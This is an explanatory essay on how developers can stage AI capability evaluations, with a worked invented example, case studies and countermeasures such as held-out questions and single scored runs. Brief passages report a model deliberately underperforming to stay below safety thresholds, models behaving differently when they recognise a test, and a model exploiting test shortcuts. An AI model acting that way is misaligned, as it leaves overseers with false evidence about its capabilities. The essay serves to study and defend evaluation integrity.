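# Preventing staged performance in AI capability evaluations

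## How a capability evaluation is arranged and where it can be staged

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, such as fixing a broken program, planning a laboratory procedure or breaking into a computer network. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, scores its answers and reports the results. Companies quote these results when they sell a model and use them to decide how much caution a release needs. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that a developer whose system looks very capable at hacking or biology may make it decline certain requests from the general public.

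The developer is the company or team that built the system, and it usually controls access to the system. The evaluator is the person or organization that tests it. Both are often part of the same company. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes a process in which a developer's internal teams assess first the model's capabilities and then its safeguards, while third parties confirm or supplement their work. An external evaluator is independent of the developer, so its results don't depend on the developer's word alone. But it still needs the developer's help to run the test, and the developer knows that the test is coming. The developer can therefore stage the evaluation, which means arranging it so that the performance shown differs from what the audience believes it is seeing.

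### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer named Marlow has trained a model, Marlow 4, and will release it in two weeks. Marlow invites Quill, a small non-profit, to measure the model's programming ability. Quill uses PatchTest, a set of 300 programs with one known fault in each. The model has to find and fix the fault, and a script then runs the repaired program to check whether it works.

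Marlow wants to print the score in its advertising. It has also promised in its safety policy to restrict the release of any model that solves more than 70 per cent of PatchTest, because a model that good at finding faults could help attackers as well as programmers.

### From checkpoint to published score

Published guidance tends to begin with the evaluator's choices. The draft announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from NIST, the American standards agency, has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anyone worried about staging has to start earlier, with the two decisions Marlow makes before Quill makes any.

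Marlow first decides which model Quill will see. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Marlow may have an early checkpoint, a final one, and another that lacks the training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer can have good reasons to supply an unusual version. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gives outside testers early checkpoints, and that those testing for cyber and biological risks worked with versions both with and without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for one evaluation. Quill depends on Marlow's honesty about which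 version it supplies. If Marlow supplies a checkpoint with extra training on PatchTest-like faults and then sells customers a different one, Quill can publish the wrong figure for the product even if it does its own work perfectly.

Marlow also decides what access Quill has to the model. With black-box access, Quill can only send inputs and read outputs, usually through an API, a connection between Quill's programs and Marlow's servers. With white-box access, it can also inspect the model's weights or internal activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places "grey-box" access between the two and adds "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, logs and source code. It reports that outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also treats information about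 the model and time to work with it as dimensions of access.

When Quill tests a model through an API, Marlow's servers handle every request. Marlow could direct Quill's account to a special model or change the model halfway through, but an odd result would not prove that it had. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes providers that silently swap in weaker or compressed models when their servers are overloaded, and mid-evaluation updates that invalidate earlier results. An evaluator who notices a change must therefore rule out innocent explanations before suspecting deliberate staging.

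Quill chooses the tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, advises evaluators to decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure before they pick a benchmark. If Quill picks a public one, Marlow can train on it, and may do so by accident, since public questions end up in the text that developers collect for training. A held-out test avoids this by using questions that the evaluator keeps from the developer and out of the model's training data. NIST has adopted this approach for an evaluation programme that keeps the test data from the models in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, a held-out test becomes less secret with use, because when Quill sends its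 private tasks through Marlow's API, they arrive on Marlow's machines. OpenAI offers some testers "zero-data retention", a promise to keep no copy, but a tester with only black-box access has to take this on trust.

The next element is the harness, the software around the model during the test, which comprises its prompts, tools, memory, and rules for retrying after a mistake. The harness matters a great deal on long tasks. Epoch AI, an independent benchmarking organisation, found that changing only the harness moved scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Performance also depends on the budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute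 in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated hacking by up to 59 per cent. Scores were still rising at the highest budget.

Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. Quill does this work, but Marlow knows the model better, so its advice is useful. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on elicitation and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. Marlow could also use its advice to stage the result. It could raise the score by supplying a harness fitted more closely to PatchTest than any a customer would have, or lower it by not mentioning a feature the model needs. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness used "compaction", a method of preserving the relevant parts of a long session. An evaluator who didn't know about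 the feature would leave it out, record a lower score and have no reason to think anything was missing.

Whether a harness misleads depends on the claim the score has to support. OpenAI's playbook distinguishes a claim about the most a system can do from a claim that one system beats another. Marlow's tailored harness would suit the first claim, but it would undermine the second unless Marlow's rivals had equally good harnesses or the report labelled the comparison plainly.

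Quill will also inflate the score during elicitation if it adjusts prompts until the model does well on certain tasks and then reports the score on those same tasks. The International Network therefore recommends separate sets: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent that the evaluator leaves untouched until the final run. For PatchTest, that might mean 5 tasks for first experiments, 225 for tuning and 70 for the published result.

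In this example, Quill then runs the test from its own office, although the model runs on Marlow's computers. Quill should keep full logs and record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of its test code. The model version is the weakest entry in that record because it is a name that Marlow assigned, and Quill has no independent way to tie it to a particular set of weights. To detect models that a provider is serving badly, the International Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and looking into large differences. This catches accidental faults, but it would not catch a developer that had produced its published scores with the same special checkpoint that it lent to the evaluator, because the two sets of scores would agree.

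Scoring leaves room for judgement even when a script does it, as in PatchTest. According to OpenAI's playbook, when METR tested the company's GPT-5.4 model, the raw results suggested that it could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without them the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The number of attempts can also affect the score. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, notes that OpenAI reported scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, by majority vote over 64 attempts for its o1 model and over 8 for its successor o3. Such changes need not deceive anyone when they are stated openly, but they show how many settings a developer can choose when it reports its own results. With an external evaluator, the developer no longer makes most of those choices.

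The developer becomes involved again at publication. OpenAI has outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It also pledges that payment never depends on the result. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. A right of approval can legitimately protect the trade secrets evaluators handle, but it would also let Marlow hold back an unfavourable paragraph or the whole report. If Marlow had invited four evaluators, it could also publicise only the figure it liked best.

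### Who gains from a false score

The motive for a high score is commercial. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmarks as an important lever for marketing, because buyers use them to choose between models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) puts the incentive into a small mathematical model. A benchmark combines several capabilities, and capability $j$ counts towards the total with weight $\omega_j$. When firm $i$ spends effort $\ell_i$ on influencing the design, the weight becomes

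$$\omega_j = \omega_j^0 + \lambda \ell_i a_{ij}$$

Here $\omega_j^0$ is the original weight, $\lambda$ is how easily a firm can influence the benchmark, and $a_{ij}$ links the firm's effort to the capabilities in which it is strong. The firm earns a reward $R(s_i)$ for its score $s_i$ and bears a cost $\kappa(\ell_i)$ for its effort, so it adds effort as long as the extra reward exceeds the extra cost. More effort is worthwhile when the stakes are higher or the benchmark is easier to influence.

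This is theory without data, and it concerns how benchmarks are designed rather than how a single test is run, but the reasoning applies to both. If preparing a special checkpoint takes the place of lobbying over the design, and $\lambda$ is the chance of getting away with it, then a countermeasure works by lowering $\lambda$ or making the preparation more expensive.

Safety rules create the motive for a low score. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out the usual procedure for testing dangerous capabilities: evaluators list ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, this triggers an action such as holding back its release. The procedure rests on the assumption that a model which fails the proxy tasks, despite the evaluators' efforts, is probably safe to deploy. Although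 Barnett and Thiergart do not say so, it follows that a failed test is worth money to the developer, because success can hold back a release. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes a model that underperforms on purpose to stay below the thresholds that bring extra scrutiny, reporting duties or limits on deployment. A low score would spare the developer the same burdens, though the paper is about the conduct of models.

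A false low score seems harder to expose than a false high one. If Quill's tasks are held out and the model solves most of them, something behind Marlow's API can solve them, whatever else Marlow has arranged. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the model may lack the skill, the harness may be poor, or Marlow may have supplied a weakened checkpoint, and Quill cannot tell these apart from outside.

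Marlow has both incentives, since its best outcome is a score just under the threshold. On the final set of 70 tasks, Marlow can release the model without restrictions if it succeeds on 49, which is exactly 70 per cent, but not if it succeeds on 50. A model with a true success rate of 70 per cent would score between roughly 59 and 81 per cent on 70 tasks about 19 times out of 20, so a deliberate shift of a few points would be indistinguishable from chance.

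A motive is not evidence that anyone acted on it. *The Benchmark Trap* criticizes the industry harshly but accepts that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

### Why the developer knows in advance

Before release, Marlow 4 exists only on computers that Marlow controls, so Quill cannot buy access to it or download it. Marlow has to open an account, send the documentation, sign the confidentiality agreement and agree on dates, and by then many of its staff know who is coming and roughly why. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators themselves often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in the same report that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

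Once a model is public, an evaluator can test it without the developer's involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations, labelling those of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 "Partnership" and those of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, two Chinese models with published weights, "No company involvement". Quill, too, could wait for the release, open an ordinary customer's account and test Marlow 4 without telling anyone. It would then be measuring the product that people use. But its result would come too late to affect the decision to release, and it would not have access to the version without safeguards, which Marlow provides only to invited testers.

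Before release, Marlow must know that Quill will test the model, but even then it need not know which tasks Quill will send or which requests from Quill's account will count towards the score.

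## Staging and legitimate preparation

A developer that knows a test is coming will prepare for it, and much of that preparation helps the evaluator. Marlow's engineers might repair a fault in the API, explain the model's features to Quill or supply the version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Whether any of this counts as staging depends on what someone later claims based on the score. Staging means arranging an evaluation so that the performance it shows differs from the performance the claim describes.

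Suppose Marlow 4 repairs 58 per cent of the PatchTest programs in the harness that customers get, and 76 per cent in a harness that Marlow's engineers built for the test. Both scores are genuine, but Marlow could still misrepresent either one. It can truthfully advertise "up to 76 per cent with a purpose-built harness", but if it gives 76 per cent as what customers should expect, the figure is 18 points too high. It could also understate the model's ability by giving 58 per cent as the most the model can do, which would keep the reported score under the 70 per cent threshold in Marlow's safety policy.

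In symbols, let $S(m,h,b)$ be the score of model version $m$ in harness $h$ with token budget $b$. The test uses one set of conditions and the claim concerns another, marked here with primes. The gap between them is

$$g = S(m,h,b) - S(m',h',b')$$

For Marlow, $g$ is +18 in the misleading advertisement and −18 in the misleading safety report. A gap caused by an overloaded server is an error, not staging, because nobody arranged it. The definition doesn't require proof that the developer wanted to deceive anyone. Outsiders can rarely get that proof, but they have a better chance of finding out which version and settings the developer chose and comparing those with the claim.

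### Maximum and ordinary performance

Psychologists have long distinguished what people can do from what they will do. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, trace the distinction to Cronbach in 1960 and to Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli, who applied it to jobs in 1988. People show their maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and only have to keep it up for a short time. They show their typical performance over a longer period, when nobody has told them to do their best and they are hardly aware that anyone might be watching.

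Klehe and Anderson asked 138 students to spend an hour and a half looking up computer-hardware prices on two retailers' websites. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter came in and watched for five minutes. The students spent 82 per cent of their time on the task during the visit, against 70 per cent before it and 59 per cent after. They entered 0.87 correct prices a minute while watched, against 0.65 before and 0.70 after. Performance during the visit also better reflected what the students knew, with a correlation of 0.50 with scores on a knowledge test, against 0.33 and 0.25 in the two unwatched periods. Watching would therefore have helped an employer identify the most knowledgeable student, but the unwatched periods gave a better estimate of how many prices to expect on a normal afternoon.

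The comparison carries over directly to a developer's staff. It carries over less well to a model, whose weights don't get tired or bored. Leaving aside models that recognise a test and behave differently, the gap between a model's best and ordinary performance comes from decisions that people make about its version, harness and budget. The argument for treating the two kinds of claim differently then runs as follows:

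1. A claim about the most a system can do is wrong if some practicable arrangement would get more out of it.
2. A poor harness, a small budget or a habit of refusing will make the measured maximum too low, so whoever makes the claim has to prepare the system well.
3. A claim about ordinary performance concerns the version, harness and budget that people really use.
4. Preparation that those people don't have raises the score without improving what they get.
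5. The same preparation can therefore be necessary for one claim and ruinous for the other, and nobody can tell from the preparation alone whether a test was staged.

For a claim about the maximum, the second term of the formula is the highest score that any harness and budget would produce, so better elicitation can only raise a negative $g$ towards zero. For a claim about ordinary performance, the second term is the score under users' actual conditions, and extra preparation pushes $g$ above zero. Nobody has tried every harness, so the true maximum is unknown, and an honest evaluator can report only the highest score anyone has achieved so far.

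The second premise should be restricted to preparation that draws out an ability the model would also show on new tasks of the same kind. If Marlow trained its model on the PatchTest answers, the score would go up but the model would be no better at finding faults. Fitting a harness too closely to one task can have a similar effect. The Decoder, a news site, describes testing with Duke University in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game environment with a hand-crafted harness and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1 per cent was a real result for the first game, but it would have been badly misleading as a measure of how well the model handles new ones.

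### The objection that every test involves preparation

Every test of a model requires someone to write the prompt, choose the tools and set the budget, and each decision affects the score. This leads to the objection that if preparation invalidates one claim about ordinary performance, it invalidates them all, and "staging" is just a pejorative term for testing.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) provides good evidence for this view. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the non-profit that makes it, uses a deliberately plain harness, in which GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. OpenAI reviewed the model's attempts and found that the harness discarded its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record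 passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, the feature that had also helped GPT-5.5 in long hacking exercises. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that its settings were more realistic, since ChatGPT and Codex use them.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score. The experiment still strengthens the objection, because it showed that using the plain harness was also a choice, which lowered the model's score by 25 points.

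The definition compares a test with a claim, so it requires neither a neutral test nor an unprepared model. A developer can fix a mismatch between test and claim by disclosing the test conditions and limiting the claim to them. For example, "GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction" is true whichever harness one prefers. Both steps are necessary. If Marlow describes its special harness in an appendix but still tells customers to expect 76 per cent, the claim remains false. And without the conditions, nobody can check even a carefully worded claim or find out how to get the same performance.

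This reply seems right to me as a matter of logic, but it leaves a practical difficulty.

"Ordinary use" covers many arrangements. Someone who uses Sol in ChatGPT gets both settings, while a programmer who connects through OpenAI's older interface may get neither. A developer can choose the most favourable arrangement and call it ordinary. It can also disclose everything where few people will look.

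### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) praised the model's ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The experimental version, which ranked second, was not the one Meta had released. Fine print in Meta's materials described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality", according to a report in The Verge quoted in Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* (2025).

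The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April. The thirty-place drop may exaggerate the difference, because many models on the list had nearly the same score. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena applied "style control", a correction for features such as length and formatting, the experimental version dropped from second to fifth, so presentation accounted for some of its rating, though apparently not all.

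Meta replied that it experimented with many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's favour that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a more serious charge, that the company had trained its models on test sets. He attributed the uneven quality that users noticed to services that were still setting the models up. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to please human voters, and announced a change to its policies.

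Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, made a fuller admission in January 2026. He told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to raise its scores, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and had other complaints about Meta's AI work, as The Decoder describes, so he was hardly neutral. But his account is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because a team can enter different versions of a model in different tests without training any of them on the questions.

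This was staging, even though Meta disclosed part of the arrangement. Meta's sentence paired the cost of one model with the score of another, and the same list invited readers to download Maverick that day. A careful reader could tell from "experimental chat version" that something was different, but not that the version was unavailable. If Meta had written that it had tuned a version for chat, was not releasing it and had scored 1417 with it, the claim would have matched the test, but it would have been a much weaker advertisement. Interconnects' critical article *Llama 4* calls the results "fake", which goes too far because people did prefer those answers. Its complaint that Meta should have released the model behind its main result is harder to dismiss.

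### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI launched the model on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9 per cent in a "Provider Adapter" harness, which retains the model's reasoning and uses compaction. Both scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $18,800 against $26,100. The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness.

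ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. Under its testing policy, it reports the results separately and labels the harness each time. Neither run was staged. The 99.9 per cent fairly represents what Astra can do on these games, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the adapter relies on documented features that any programmer can use. Meta's customers had no comparable way to obtain the chat version of Maverick.

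The 99.9 per cent figure becomes a problem when it appears next to other models' scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces it in the opening paragraph, mentions the harness in a footnote, and then lists it in the results table beside 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still an enormous improvement. OpenAI had also known since July that the adapter's two features nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games. The claim about Astra alone is therefore sound, but the comparison with Sol fails the definition despite the footnote. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison without mentioning the harness.

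*The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on models with published weights, found that 22 had taken some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight had rerun the rival models under a single setup. Sometimes a developer can't run another company's model and has to copy its scores. But unless the report marks the copied scores, readers can't tell how much of a difference comes from the models and how much from how they were tested.

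OpenAI's table also changed after publication. Fortune (2026) compared saved copies and found that the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, went from 87.8 per cent to 78 and then to 83, while Astra's stayed at 97.6. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the checkpoint, the harness and the run. According to The Next Web, a draft for journalists had given Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent. This matches ARC Prize's result for the adapter at maximum effort, whereas 99.9 per cent is the highest result across six effort levels. OpenAI states below its table that it reports the maximum at any effort, which is reasonable for a claim about what Astra can do but less useful to a customer who will use one setting. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considers such late revisions routine, but suggested that developers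 say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

### Google's Gemini video

Disclosure in the wrong place was already a problem in December 2023, when Google published a video in which its new model, Gemini, appeared to follow moving pictures and discuss them aloud in real time. Android Authority reported that Google told Bloomberg it had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". A few days later, Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told Fortune (2023) that "the video is completely real" and that all the prompts and responses were real too.

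She may have been right about that, but the video was still staged. A demo can mislead an audience about a model even if nobody wrote the model's answers for it. Viewers saw a quick spoken exchange about live events, but the model had received typed prompts and still pictures. The YouTube description disclosed that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, according to TechRadar's *That mind-blowing Gemini AI demo was staged, Google admits*. To learn about the typed prompts and still pictures, viewers had to find a separate blog post for developers, which Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, drew attention to after the launch.

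### A danger test with a weak harness

In the cases so far, the arrangement made a product look better. An arrangement can also make a model look less capable. Suppose Marlow runs its own danger test on Marlow 4 before release, using PatchTest in a plain harness that discards the model's reasoning. The model scores 45 per cent. Marlow publishes the harness, the budget and every log, and announces that Marlow 4 is safely below the 70 per cent threshold.

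Marlow has hidden nothing about the test, but its conclusion doesn't follow. The threshold is based on what an attacker could get out of the model, and a competent attacker would switch on the missing features. Sol's score on the puzzle games nearly tripled when OpenAI switched them on. The gain might be much smaller for finding faults in programs, which is a different task, but Marlow 4's score would need to rise by only a little over half to cross the threshold. Marlow could claim only that its model scores 45 per cent in this particular harness, which would be true but of no use in deciding whether to restrict the release.

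Whether Marlow staged the test depends on what it knew. If its engineers had already seen 76 per cent in a better harness and chose the plain one for the official run, they staged the test. If they had never tried anything better, they were careless, and the claim of safety has just as little support. Quill could try to find out which happened by asking for the highest score from any internal run, but it would need access to Marlow's records to check the answer.

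Carelessness of this sort may also last longer than carelessness that hurts sales. OpenAI investigated Sol's results because it was puzzled by a low score on a well-known benchmark, and it had a strong commercial reason to find the cause. A developer has much less reason to investigate a low score on a danger test, because that result is good news for it.

### How often published scores hold up

These cases became known because something about them was odd, so they can't show how common inflated scores are. Epoch AI made a more systematic check with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in science. It took one model from each of eight developers, in each case the best performer that it had tested itself, and compared the published score with its own. It divided the difference by the standard error of its own result:

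$$z = \frac{\text{published score} - \text{Epoch's score}}{\text{standard error}}$$

Epoch chose a 5 per cent significance level, so a value of $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96 would count as a real discrepancy.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Standard error | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
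| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

No model came close to the limit, and Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average excess was 1.1 points. The uncertainty in that average is about one point, so the developers may have inflated their scores slightly or not at all.

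The check can detect only large discrepancies. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer's score must differ from Epoch's by roughly 4 to 6 points to be flagged. The check would also miss a model trained on GPQA's questions, which are public, because that model would do well in Epoch's runs too. The comparison therefore supports the claim that these developers reported their GPQA results accurately, but not that the results reflect scientific ability. Epoch also warns that one benchmark and one model per developer may not represent the rest.

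Llama 4 Maverick passed this check, although Meta's LMArena rating belonged to a different version. A possible explanation is that anyone can download Maverick and run GPQA on it, so someone would soon have caught an inflated score. Nobody could reproduce the LMArena rating until LMArena added the released version and collected new votes. If the GPQA scores were accurate because they are easy to check, we can't assume the same accuracy for tests that outsiders can't repeat, which include most tests of unreleased models.

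## Rules that limit preparation for the test

Readers who can't repeat a test have to rely on the conditions in which the developer took it. Benchmark organisers try to make those conditions trustworthy by setting rules about what a developer may see beforehand, how often it may take the test and which model it may enter.

### Held-out questions

A held-out test stops a developer from training on the questions or fitting a harness to them. ARC Prize divides its puzzles into three sets with different levels of access. Anyone can download the public set. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set, which ARC Prize uses to judge its competition for open-source programs. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set.

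Whether a puzzle set is private or semi-private depends on where the model runs. Competition entrants submit their code to Kaggle, a competition platform that runs it without internet access, so the private puzzles never leave Kaggle. Companies such as OpenAI don't share their models' weights, so ARC Prize must send the semi-private puzzles to their servers. It requires a zero-data-retention agreement from every provider, accepts that some puzzles may leak anyway, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

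ARC Prize enforced the retention rule when it declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. By July 2026, ARC Prize was publishing semi-private scores for a later Anthropic model, as its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows. Refusing to test is the only sure protection short of encrypted testing, which would keep the questions unreadable to the developer, but it leaves the public without an independent score.

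Comparing public and hidden scores can reveal that a developer has fitted its system to the public questions. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won the 2020 competition scored 39 per cent on the public puzzles and 17 per cent on the semi-private ones, while a newer entry by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42 and 43 per cent. ARC Prize now verifies an outside submission only if the two scores agree within 10 points on the first version of the benchmark, 3 on the second and 15 on the third. The 2020 program, with a gap of 22 points, would fail this check. The margin is tightest for the second version because its makers evened out the difficulty of the tasks, a change that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes.

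This check works only while the hidden set hasn't leaked, since a developer that had trained on both sets would do well on both. ARC Prize therefore also watches whether the gap between the two scores narrows over the years, which can be a sign of leakage. But the gap also narrows when models can solve nearly every task, so this sign is hardest to interpret when scores are very high.

OpenAI held most of the questions in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark from the start. It commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but a holdout set, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. In the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch acknowledged that its contract had limited what it could disclose and that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch was still preparing the holdout set at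 that point, so it couldn't yet vouch for the score OpenAI had announced for o3.

The holdout later provided evidence on whether OpenAI had trained on the problems it was given. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers the 48 hardest problems. OpenAI had 28 of them with solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once. Five were among the 20 held back (25 per cent) and three were among the 28 OpenAI had (11 per cent). Training on the 28 would have raised the solve rate on those problems relative to the others. This result is much better evidence than a verbal promise, though eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small effect.

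Developers can prepare for a test's format even when its questions are hidden. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, bars harnesses that were built for ARC-AGI-3 or contain knowledge of its format. He allows general API settings if every customer can use them and the developer didn't create them for the benchmark. ARC Prize can enforce these rules because it runs the tests with its own published code.

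Limits on training are harder to enforce. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests that the company may have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it used the real ones. On Witness, another private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, which was not significantly different from the scores of two earlier models. This is consistent with training on puzzles similar to ARC-AGI-3's, but the two sets of games may need different skills.

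### Questions written after the model is frozen

A developer can't train on a question that nobody had written when training ended. Fresh questions therefore require less trust than held-out ones, as long as the evaluator knows that the model hasn't changed since. In its 2025 competition, ARC Prize made entrants share their solutions before they saw their final scores, so they couldn't revise the code in response. Quill has no similar assurance that a model behind an API hasn't changed.

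Open mathematical problems are an extreme case, because no one has a solution to train on. Epoch AI uses them in a benchmark that requires proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Each problem loses this protection once someone solves it. Epoch expects published solutions to enter training data and has no strong safeguard against that.

LMArena, now called Arena, gets new questions from its users every day, but these tend to resemble old questions, which developers can train on. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model with different proportions of Arena conversations. Raising the proportion from zero to 70 per cent lifted the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions resembling those on the site. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model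 as the judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a developer would gain on the live site, but it makes it likely that practice on old questions helps with new ones.

### A single scored attempt

A developer that never sees the questions can still take the test repeatedly and report the most convenient result. Suppose Marlow 4 can really solve 73 per cent of PatchTest, so Marlow's safety policy would restrict its release, and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. One run has about a 16 per cent chance of coming in at or below the 70 per cent threshold. If Marlow does ten runs, the chance that at least one of them does so is

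$$1 - 0.841^{10} \approx 0.82$$

Marlow could then report only that run, and every log it handed over would be genuine.

ARC Prize uses a single run for each score and warns developers not to treat its tests as a development tool. The single-run rule still allows developers to choose between settings, as OpenAI did when it quoted GPT-6 Astra's best result from six effort levels. ARC Prize also caps the cost of a run at $10,000. Both published costs for Astra are well over that, so either they cover more than one run or ARC Prize made an exception.

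An average of ten runs would be more precise than the result of a single attempt and no easier to manipulate, as long as Marlow and Quill agreed on ten beforehand and counted all of them.

### Limits on private submissions

Developers can enter unreleased models on LMArena under anonymous labels, see how voters rate them, then decide which to release. This gives them an advantage even when the models are equally good, because every rating contains some chance error.

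Suppose ten variants have the same true rating, and their measured ratings vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each has a 93.3 per cent chance of scoring less than 15 points above the truth. The chance that all ten do so is $0.933^{10}$, or about one half, so the best of them is as likely as not to be at least 15 points too high. The expected excess for the best of $N$ variants is

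$$\mathbb{E}[\text{excess}] = \sigma c_N, \qquad c_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, N \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability.

| Variants tested | $c_N$ | Expected excess when $\sigma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
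| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

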